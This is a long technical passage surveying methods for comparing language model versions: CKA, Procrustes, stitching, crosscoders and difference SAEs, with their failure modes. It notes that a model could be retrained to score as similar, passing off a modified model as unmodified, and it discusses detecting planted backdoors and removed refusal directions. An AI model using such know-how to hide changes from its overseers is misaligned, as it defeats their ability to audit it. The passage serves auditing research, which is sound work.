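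On the stress tests, the correlations were weak or close to zero for every metric, including Procrustes, which had been the most consistent elsewhere. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because the models varied too little in accuracy, or because two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

Some evidence suggests that similarity scores can detect real differences between models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reported that both CKA and stitching separated language models that generalised to an unfamiliar test set from models that didn't. CKA also showed that one Pythia model was unusually dissimilar to the rest of its family, and that model turned out to have inconsistencies in its architecture. A low score can be worth investigating, but the stress tests show that a high score can't rule out a difference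 in behaviour.

### A single point can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA can collapse when almost nothing has changed. Take a layer's centred activations $X$, one point per input, and split the points into a group $S$, which makes up a share $\rho$ of them, and the rest. Move the rest a distance $c$ in one direction, all together, so that nothing changes within either group. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the moved version approaches

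$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. The participation ratio, PR, measures the activations' effective number of dimensions. It is 100 if the activations spread equally along 100 directions, and 1 if they all lie along a line.

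The limit is low because the gap between the two groups eventually dominates the moved version's dot products. CKA then measures little more than how strongly the original activations separated those groups.

After centring, moving one point is the same as moving all the others away from it, so $S$ can be a single point. Suppose there are 10,001 points, the participation ratio is 100, and the moving point starts at an average distance from the centre. Then $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1/10,000, the middle factor is 1, and the square root is 10, so CKA falls to 0.001 even though the other 10,000 points haven't moved relative to one another.

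The point does have to move a long way. In this example, CKA is still about 0.7 when the outlier is 30 times as far from the centre as a typical point, and about 0.1 at 100 times. Procrustes is less vulnerable because it doesn't square the singular values. At 100 times, the squared Procrustes distance would be about 0.6 on its scale from 0 to 2, which still falsely indicates a difference, but a smaller one than CKA does.

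Davari and colleagues saw the same effect in an image classifier with ten classes. They took its activations on 10,000 images and shifted those for one class away from the boundaries between classes. CKA soon dropped to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Such a shift can easily be harmless in a network, because it doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

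They also found high scores between networks that had learned very different things. In the early layers, a normally trained classifier had a high CKA score with a network that had memorised random labels and with one that had never been trained.

Finally, they retrained a classifier to produce CKA scores of their choice between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original's. They could make all the layers score as similar or all as different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores form pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. In one of the retrained networks they examined, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, which is the change the theorem describes, although they hadn't explicitly trained for it.

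These comparisons were between layers of one network. The same approach might also work between two versions of a model, which would let someone pass off a modified model as unmodified by training it to have a high CKA with the original. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the problematic shifts. They advise particular caution when the tester doesn't know or control how a model was made, as with models downloaded from the internet, and they suggest using several metrics together.

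### Very large activations in language models

Language models naturally produce extreme outliers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) defines a model as having massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. These activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on very few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why they occur most consistently on the first token of a text. Attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. The first token has only itself to draw on, so attention transforms it the same way whatever the prompt. Something similar can happen with full stops and line breaks.

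Fine-tuning seems to leave these outliers in the same dimensions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found them in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of both LLaMA2-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version fine-tuned to process images. An outlier that both versions share raises their CKA, while an outlier in only one version lowers it.

Suppose two layers each have 4,096 ordinary directions with a variance of 1, completely unrelated between the models, plus one direction that jumps to 1,000 on the first token of every 100-token text. The variance along that direction is about 9,900. CKA weights directions by squared variance, so it is

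$$\frac{9900^2}{9900^2 + 4096} \approx 0.99996.$$

The two layers have nothing in common except where each text begins.

Real models can come close to this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50–90% of the variance there. Other models, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of components. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging activations over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.000, because of one early token. The paper left out the first token before computing CKA and Procrustes.

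Other remedies work on dimensions rather than tokens. For Gemma 3 models, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) set the offending dimensions to zero before comparing directions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions drove most of the variability in similarity scores, though the models' behaviour depended on them much less. It recommends standardising the dimensions, or rescaling them all to the same variance.

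*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that some other dimensions are large on most tokens rather than on a few. The choice of remedy matters because leaving out the first token doesn't correct for those dimensions.

All these remedies remove something from the comparison that may matter. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, setting massive activations to zero in a running model severely damages its performance, while replacing them with their average value does little harm. Their average level is therefore important, and a tester who leaves these activations out of the score should compare them separately.

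### Too few inputs

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, as if two layers of 8,192 neurons had each processed 200 inputs. The CKA between the two sets was 0.976.

Similarity scores can be misleadingly high because of the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, which contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always large. Two random vectors in 8,192 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are close to zero by comparison, and the tables look alike. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the diagonal's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

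Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of random data. For $N$ inputs and two layers of equal width $P$, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

With 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, this gives the 0.976 that Tang and colleagues measured. A 4,096-neuron layer would score 0.80 by chance on 1,000 inputs and 0.05 on the 75,804 tokens that Kornblith and colleagues used.

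The formula assumes that activations spread equally in every direction. If they don't, the participation ratio roughly replaces $P$, so real activations should show less inflation than random numbers.

The standard remedy, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonals and makes a small adjustment for centring. It cut the random-number score from 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling one set of inputs as a control, so that the rows no longer correspond. They saw the need for this when they compared image networks with brain recordings, because ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), with 25,000 inputs, the debiased score after shuffling was at most 0.00054.

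Scores can also be too low. Kang and colleagues showed that reading only some of the neurons lowers both CCA and CKA. This is mainly a problem for neuroscientists, since a developer can read every neuron in a model.

But debiasing doesn't make a score easy to interpret. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. The debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training had made the models more alike, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

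A further comparison added the fine-tuned "Instruct" version of each model, for 14 models in total, all at layer 18. Debiasing lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646. A base model and its own Instruct version averaged 0.801, but there were exceptions. For example, Qwen3-1.7b-Base scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5-7b-Base, a separately trained model from the same developer (0.685), than with its own Instruct version (0.674).

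Tang and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, and they used only the last token of each question. Even so, their result shows that a score near 0.68 could come either from a model and its fine-tuned version or from two models trained separately.

### Comparing the score with chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any metric with a known maximum. The tester shuffles the inputs of one model, recomputes the score, and repeats this, 200 times in their experiments. The shuffled scores show what the metric gives when there is no relationship. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of them exceed, and 1 is a perfect score, the calibrated score is

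$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Anything at or below $\tau$ becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Calibration also corrects for reporting only the best match between layers. Testers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Correcting each pair separately doesn't fully account for this, so Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and compare the real best match with the best shuffled matches.

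Calibrating similarity scores changed a published conclusion, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations converge as the models improve, even between text models and image models. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a metric that checks only whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both models.

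The guarantee holds only if the tester can fairly shuffle the inputs. Tokens from the same document are related, so the tester would have to shuffle them in a way that accounts for which document each came from.

Calibration shows whether two models are more similar than chance, which is already obvious for two checkpoints of one model. In the lost-direction example, where an update removed the refusal signal, CKA was 0.99995. If the chance level were 0.1, calibration would lower the score only to 0.99994. It would be more useful to compare the score with those of harmless updates.

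### No metric is best everywhere

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests in *ReSi*. Some tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues. In others, the *ReSi* team deliberately trained groups of models differently, for instance on true or random labels, and checked whether models scored as more alike within a group than across groups.

Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the closely related distance correlation.

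The measure that does best on average can still do badly on a particular test. For BERT models that classified film reviews, CKA's correlation was −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in output probabilities. Another test used groups of models that relied to different degrees on a planted shortcut that gave away the answer. CKA scored 0.38 at separating the groups, where 1 would be perfect, and the best measures reached only 0.64. On an equivalent test with image classifiers, CKA scored 1.00.

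Small choices in preparing the data also had large effects. The benchmark includes two forms of Procrustes that differ only in whether the tester first scales both sets of activations to the same overall size. The form with scaling scored 0.49 at separating BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, while the form without scaling scored 0.86. In this case, much of the information that separated the models was in the overall size of the activations, which most testers remove because they assume it doesn't matter.

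### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Model stitching can also mislead, though it seems safer than a similarity score because it tests whether one model can use another's activations. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed between models that represent very different information. They stitched together models with very different biases, and models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data. Stitching also worked with random noise, as long as the noise was clustered.

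Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced the problem with a classifier trained on photos that each contained a coloured pixel whose colour indicated the class. On ordinary photos, this classifier did little better than chance. Yet when they stitched its deeper layers into a normal classifier, the combined model agreed closely with the normal one on photos with the pixel. A likely reason is that the deep layers of both models sort images into ten clusters, one for each class, so the map between them only has to match each cluster to its counterpart, whatever the clusters are based on.

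The map can also learn a shortcut that neither model had learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched together two models trained on images without telltale pixels, but added such pixels to the stitching data. The joined model came to depend on them.

Invariance-aware stitching addresses this problem by changing the images used to train the map. For each photo, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the noise until the front model's activations at the stitching layer nearly match those for the photo. It then trains the map to reproduce the end model's own response to these synthetic images, and tests the joined model on real photos.

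If the front model relies only on the pixel, a synthetic image can be noise everywhere else. A normal end model's response to that image will have little to do with the photo's class, so the map learns nothing useful. With this method, agreement between the pixel-reading classifier and the normal one fell to chance.

The method also revealed differences between classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors) and classifiers without that training. Ordinary stitching had made the two kinds look similar. A developer would want to know if an update had removed a model's resistance to attack.

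Athanasiadis and colleagues have tested the remedy only on image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to check it against. Adapting it to language models would take some work, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can.

Stitching can support a high CKA score, but it adds less support than a fully independent test would. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derived a bound on the stitching error from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA.

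### The same score for different changes

A tester who avoids all of these errors might still not know what changed. In the lost-direction example, the second direction had the same variance as the one that carried the refusal signal. Suppose the second direction carries the choice between British and American spelling. Removing it would then produce exactly the same CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes scores as removing the refusal direction.

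More inputs or a better estimator can't tell the two updates apart, because their true scores are equal. Stitching could, but only if the tester already suspected one of them. Otherwise the tester has to work out what each direction responds to.

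## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A tester can use a crosscoder to look up which texts each direction in the activations responds to and whether both models use that direction. The crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for studying one model at a time.

### Many concepts in few neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what a layer represents by examining its neurons one by one. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap (Lindsey et al.). A feature here is roughly a concept, such as a topic, a tone or a grammatical role.

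For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the next layer receives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product for each of those concepts is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most passages are unrelated to most topics.

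An SAE tries to undo this packing. It is a small network that trains on a layer's recorded activations while the model itself stays fixed. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

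Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token, and $d_i$ is its output direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, called L1 because it adds up sizes. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so training leaves most of them at zero. The penalty includes the direction's length because otherwise training could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms, with a higher value giving fewer active features and a larger reconstruction error.

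This loss doesn't require the features to make sense to people. Many do, but *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that SAEs don't decompose activations completely and that their interpretability can vary between training runs.

### One dictionary for two models

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that SAEs trained separately on two versions of a model can't be compared directly. Feature 512 in one SAE has no connection to feature 512 in the other. A tester could try to match the features, but SAE training is partly random, so even two SAEs trained on the same model would differ. A feature without a match might therefore come from a difference between the SAEs rather than between the models.

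A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both. Lindsey and colleagues designed it partly to follow features through the layers of a single model, but the same equations work for the same layer in two models. The tester runs the same text through both and records a pair of activations for each token, $x^{\mathrm{base}}$ from the model before fine-tuning (the base model) and $x^{\mathrm{ft}}$ from the one after. The encoder reads both and produces a single list of strengths, the joint code:

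$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{base}}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\mathrm{base}} + W^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\mathrm{ft}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Each feature has two output directions, $d_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$. The decoder uses the same strengths with each set of directions to rebuild each model's activations. The loss, averaged over tokens, is

$$\lVert x^{\mathrm{base}}-\hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert x^{\mathrm{ft}}-\hat{x}^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert\big).$$

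For an invented example, take a layer of two neurons and two features, with the constants $b$ set to zero. A "recipe" feature has the direction (3, 4) in both models. A "refusal" feature has the direction (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 2) in the fine-tuned one. On a token in a request for a poisonous recipe, the recipe feature has strength 2 and the refusal feature has strength 1. The rebuilt activations are

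$$\hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}} = 2\,(3,4) + 1\,(0,0) = (6,8), \qquad \hat{x}^{\mathrm{ft}} = 2\,(3,4) + 1\,(0,2) = (6,10).$$

If the real activations are (6, 8) and (6, 10.5), the two reconstruction errors are 0 and 0.25. The recipe feature adds 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 to the sparsity penalty, and the refusal feature adds 1 × (0 + 2) = 2. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss on this token is 0.25 + 0.22 = 0.47.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

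The method depends on using the sum of the two lengths in the penalty. The obvious alternative is to place the two models' activations end to end and train an ordinary SAE on them. Each feature would then have a single direction spanning both models' activations, and its length in the penalty would be $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert d^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert^2}$.

Suppose training also gave the refusal feature a small direction in the base model, of length 0.1. The summed length would rise from 2 to 2.1, but the joint length would rise only from 2 to $\sqrt{4.01} \approx 2.0025$, a fortieth of that increase. Real activations are noisy, and almost any small direction can reduce the error slightly, so training with a penalty on the joint length leaves small directions in place. With a penalty on the summed length, training removes any that don't reduce the error enough to offset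 the larger increase in the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in the gradients of the two penalties.

Penalizing the joint length also favors shared features over separate ones. The recipe feature's two directions have a joint length of 7.1, while two separate features of length 5, one for each model, have a total length of 10. Penalizing the sum removes this preference, because the recipe feature's two lengths also add up to 10. However, since the sum penalizes both options equally, the crosscoder can also split a concept both models have into two features that each falsely appear exclusive to one model.

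Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum produces exclusive features but the joint length doesn't. The joint length gives a better reconstruction for a given number of active features, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest it may be preferable when the differences between models don't matter.

### Reading the result

After training, the tester sorts the features by their relative decoder norm:

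$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature. A value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0 means that only the base model has it. The table includes the two invented features above and adds a third, for questions.

| Feature | Base direction | Fine-tuned direction | Relative decoder norm | Cosine similarity |
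|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5 | 1 |
| Refusal | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 / (0 + 2) = 1 | undefined |
| Question | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 0 |

The question feature's two decoder vectors are perpendicular, so the layers above receive a different signal in each model. Relative decoder norm doesn't detect this difference because it compares only the vectors' lengths, which are as similar for the question feature as for the recipe feature. A tester therefore also has to check the angle between a shared feature's two vectors. The angle is informative only if the two models' neurons correspond, as they mostly do between a fine-tuned model and its parent.

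Real features rarely land exactly on 0, 0.5 or 1, so the tester also needs cut-offs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if its relative decoder norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues scale the measure differently:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert,\ \lVert d^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

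The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. Minder and colleagues set their cut-off for features exclusive to the fine-tuned model at 0.9, which a feature reaches when its fine-tuned direction is five times as long as its base direction. On the other measure, a feature reaches 0.95 when its fine-tuned direction is nineteen times as long. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

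### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. They used the middle layer of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, and nearly all the rest were shared.

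Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative, as with the invented question feature. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth.

Some of the exclusive features made sense. Several found only in the base model represented conversations between a person and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One of these represented dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples, and they could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

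Within days, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder had 16,384 features, about seven for each of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, and trained on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chatbot conversations. The same three groups of features appeared, and most shared features were again closely aligned. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model, whereas Anthropic's two models had nearly equal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found near-equal numbers in Anthropic's models again, and they think something particular to those models or their training setup causes this.

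Kissane and colleagues also measured how much the crosscoder left out. On average, 81 features were active on a token, and together they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones raised the next-token prediction loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. This is about 5% of the increase caused by setting the activations to zero, but it still cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third on a typical prediction. The part that the crosscoder fails to rebuild could contain an important difference between the models.

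### BatchTopK

The L1 penalty increases with both the number of active features and their strength. If all directions have the same length, one feature with strength 10 adds as much to the penalty as ten features with strength 1. Training therefore tends to shrink features that are needed for a good reconstruction.

BatchTopK limits the number of active features directly. During training, it ranks every feature on every token in a batch of $n$ tokens by $f_i\,(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert)$. It keeps the $n \times k$ highest-ranked activations and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 100$, it keeps 100,000 activations, an average of 100 per token, so a complicated token might have 150 active features and a simple one 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are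 in the batch.

Since the loss no longer penalises length, a feature's direction in one model shrinks towards zero only if it doesn't help rebuild that model's activations. Minder and colleagues therefore introduced BatchTopK to crosscoders to reduce the number of false exclusive features. They also tried ranking features by joint length instead of summed length, but this didn't find more features that were genuinely specific to the chat model.

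### Training on the difference

A crosscoder has to describe everything that both models represent in order to find the small part that differs. A difference SAE, or diff-SAE, skips most of this work. It is an ordinary SAE that trains on the difference between the two models' activations, which Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes as

$$\Delta = x^{\mathrm{ft}} - x^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\Delta + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

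In the poisonous-recipe example, the recipe feature cancels out and $\Delta$ is (0, 2.5), which lies entirely along the refusal direction.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared the crosscoder and the diff-SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the difference that each method reconstructed, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this narrowed the gap between the output probabilities and the chat model's, compared with adding nothing. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder's features missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so a larger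 dictionary doesn't explain its advantage.

Kumar also reports that diff-SAEs were much better than a crosscoder at finding a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. But the crosscoder's penalty in that experiment didn't include the direction lengths, so the result is only weak evidence about the standard design.

The subtraction in a diff-SAE makes sense only if the two layers have the same width and their neurons line up, so diff-SAEs suit checkpoints of one model but not models with different architectures. Subtraction also discards information about what the models share. If the recipe concept had strength 2 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned one, the difference would be (3, 4), the same as for a new concept with that direction and strength 1.

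### Differences that a tester can check

Removing the refusal direction can give the same CKA score as removing the spelling direction. A crosscoder or diff-SAE with enough features would list the two directions separately, each with the texts where it is most active.

The descriptions can be specific. Among the features exclusive to Gemma's chat model, Minder and colleagues found one that was active on a request for bomb-making instructions and another that was active on a statement of dislike for French people. Neither was active on the other text. To describe many features, they gave a language model texts on which each feature was active and asked it to explain the feature. They then tested whether the explanation could be used to distinguish new texts on which the feature was active from similar texts on which it was inactive.

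Testers can also check a feature's description by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, studied a diff-SAE feature from Gemma 2 2B that seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. They joined the base model's lower layers to the chat model's upper layers and gave this hybrid a greeting that offered help with "any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. When they added the feature's direction, the figure fell to 2%. Subtracting a different feature's direction stopped the chat model from following requests to play a character.

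Anthropic warns that a single diff can turn up thousands of features. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 700 hours to check the exclusive features in the Claude comparison.

### What the comparison assumes

Most of these comparisons cover one layer. If an update changes only the weights above that layer, its activations stay the same on any fixed text, so there is no difference for a crosscoder to find. Versions A and C of the toy network differ in this way. A crosscoder can cover more layers, and Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models. But each added layer requires more computation, since training a crosscoder takes as much as training a separate SAE of the same size for every layer.

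The methods also assume that models represent concepts as directions that add together, with few active at once. Neurons may be a better starting point than this assumption suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that resembles the toy networks, form as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. This result does not directly cover the residual stream, which the crosscoders above used, but it weakens the argument that a learned dictionary is always necessary.

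The training text matters too, because a feature that is never active in it can't enter the dictionary. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left out chat transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%. Formatting can also exclude features. Kissane and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" instead of using Gemma's official chat format, which often broke the base model, though they suspected that some chat features were active mainly on that format's special markers. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mostly on such markers.

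Even a feature that is truly exclusive to the fine-tuned model may not represent a new concept. The model might instead apply an old concept to new situations, and Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder can't distinguish the two cases. Both could matter for safety, but they would need different explanations of what the training did.

The hardest assumption to justify is that a difference in features reflects a difference in computation. A dictionary describes a layer's activations without explaining how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how much this can leave out. With a standard crosscoder on a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved just 10% of an MLP block's performance, so the block's output depended heavily on combinations of features.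 *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) develops another method, which models the computation inside the MLP blocks instead of their activations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found features that identified expected differences in behaviour, but they acknowledge that nobody has established whether such features reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

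## When does a crosscoder report a difference that is not there?

Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features in their Claude comparison. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* similarly reports that most features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B looked like noise. One explanation is that many of these features weren't exclusive.

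Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce such errors, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. They described both in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, the first version of their paper on sparsity artifacts.

### Complete shrinkage

Because the L1 penalty grows with a direction's length, training can drop a weak direction even when the model really has the concept.

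Suppose a feature's activation is fixed at 1, and the concept it stands for has a true strength of $b$ in one of the models. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of length, training chooses the length $d$ that minimises

$$(b-d)^2 + 0.4\,d.$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(b-d)+0.4$, which is zero at $d = b - 0.2$. If $b$ is below 0.2, the slope is positive at every length from zero upwards, so the cheapest choice is zero. Therefore

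$$d = \max(0,\ b-0.2).$$

Suppose an update raises a concept's strength from 0.15 to 0.25, and the crosscoder learns a length of 0 for the old model and 0.05 for the new one. The relative decoder norm is then 0.05 / (0 + 0.05) = 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the new model. The true strengths would have given 0.25 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.625, which is far from any cut-off for exclusive features. When a stronger concept increases by the same amount, from 1.15 to 1.25, the learned lengths give 0.525, and the feature is correctly classified as shared.

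In real training the short direction ends up close to zero rather than exactly there. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that a standard crosscoder practically never produces a length of exactly zero. (Their own design forces some lengths to zero, which brings its own false positives.)

### Latent decoupling

The other error can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The L1 penalty is the same for one shared recipe feature as for two exclusive ones, one per model, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

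Training has a reason to break the tie in favor of the pair if the two models use the concept on partly different texts. Say both use it for cookbooks, only the base model uses it for restaurant menus, and only the chat model uses it for questions about diets. The clearest description has three features, one for each case. But under the L1 penalty, two features do equally well: one for all the base model's uses (cookbooks and menus) and one for all the chat model's uses (cookbooks and diets). Using two features instead of three also frees a dictionary entry for something else.

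The chat model's feature then gets the label "exclusive", although the base model has the same concept at the same strength on every cookbook, where another feature reconstructs it. The label has some basis, because the chat model does use the concept in a new place. But a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the update taught the model about recipes.

### Measuring how much of a feature the other model has

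Latent scaling tests for both errors. It takes a feature that the crosscoder has labelled chat-only and finds how much of it the base model's activations contain. For feature $j$, it solves the least-squares problem

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2,$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the feature's strength on token $i$, $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ is its direction in the chat model, and $y_i$ is a target that may or may not contain the concept. The solution needs no further training:

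$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\langle d_j^{\mathrm{chat}},\, y_i\rangle}{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

In a simple case from Minder and colleagues, the feature is either on or off and its direction has length 1. Then $\beta$ is the size of the concept in the target multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is on.

They solve the problem for two kinds of target in each model. One is the reconstruction error, calculated with feature $j$'s own contribution left out of the reconstruction. The other is the reconstruction itself. Dividing the base model's result by the chat model's gives two ratios:

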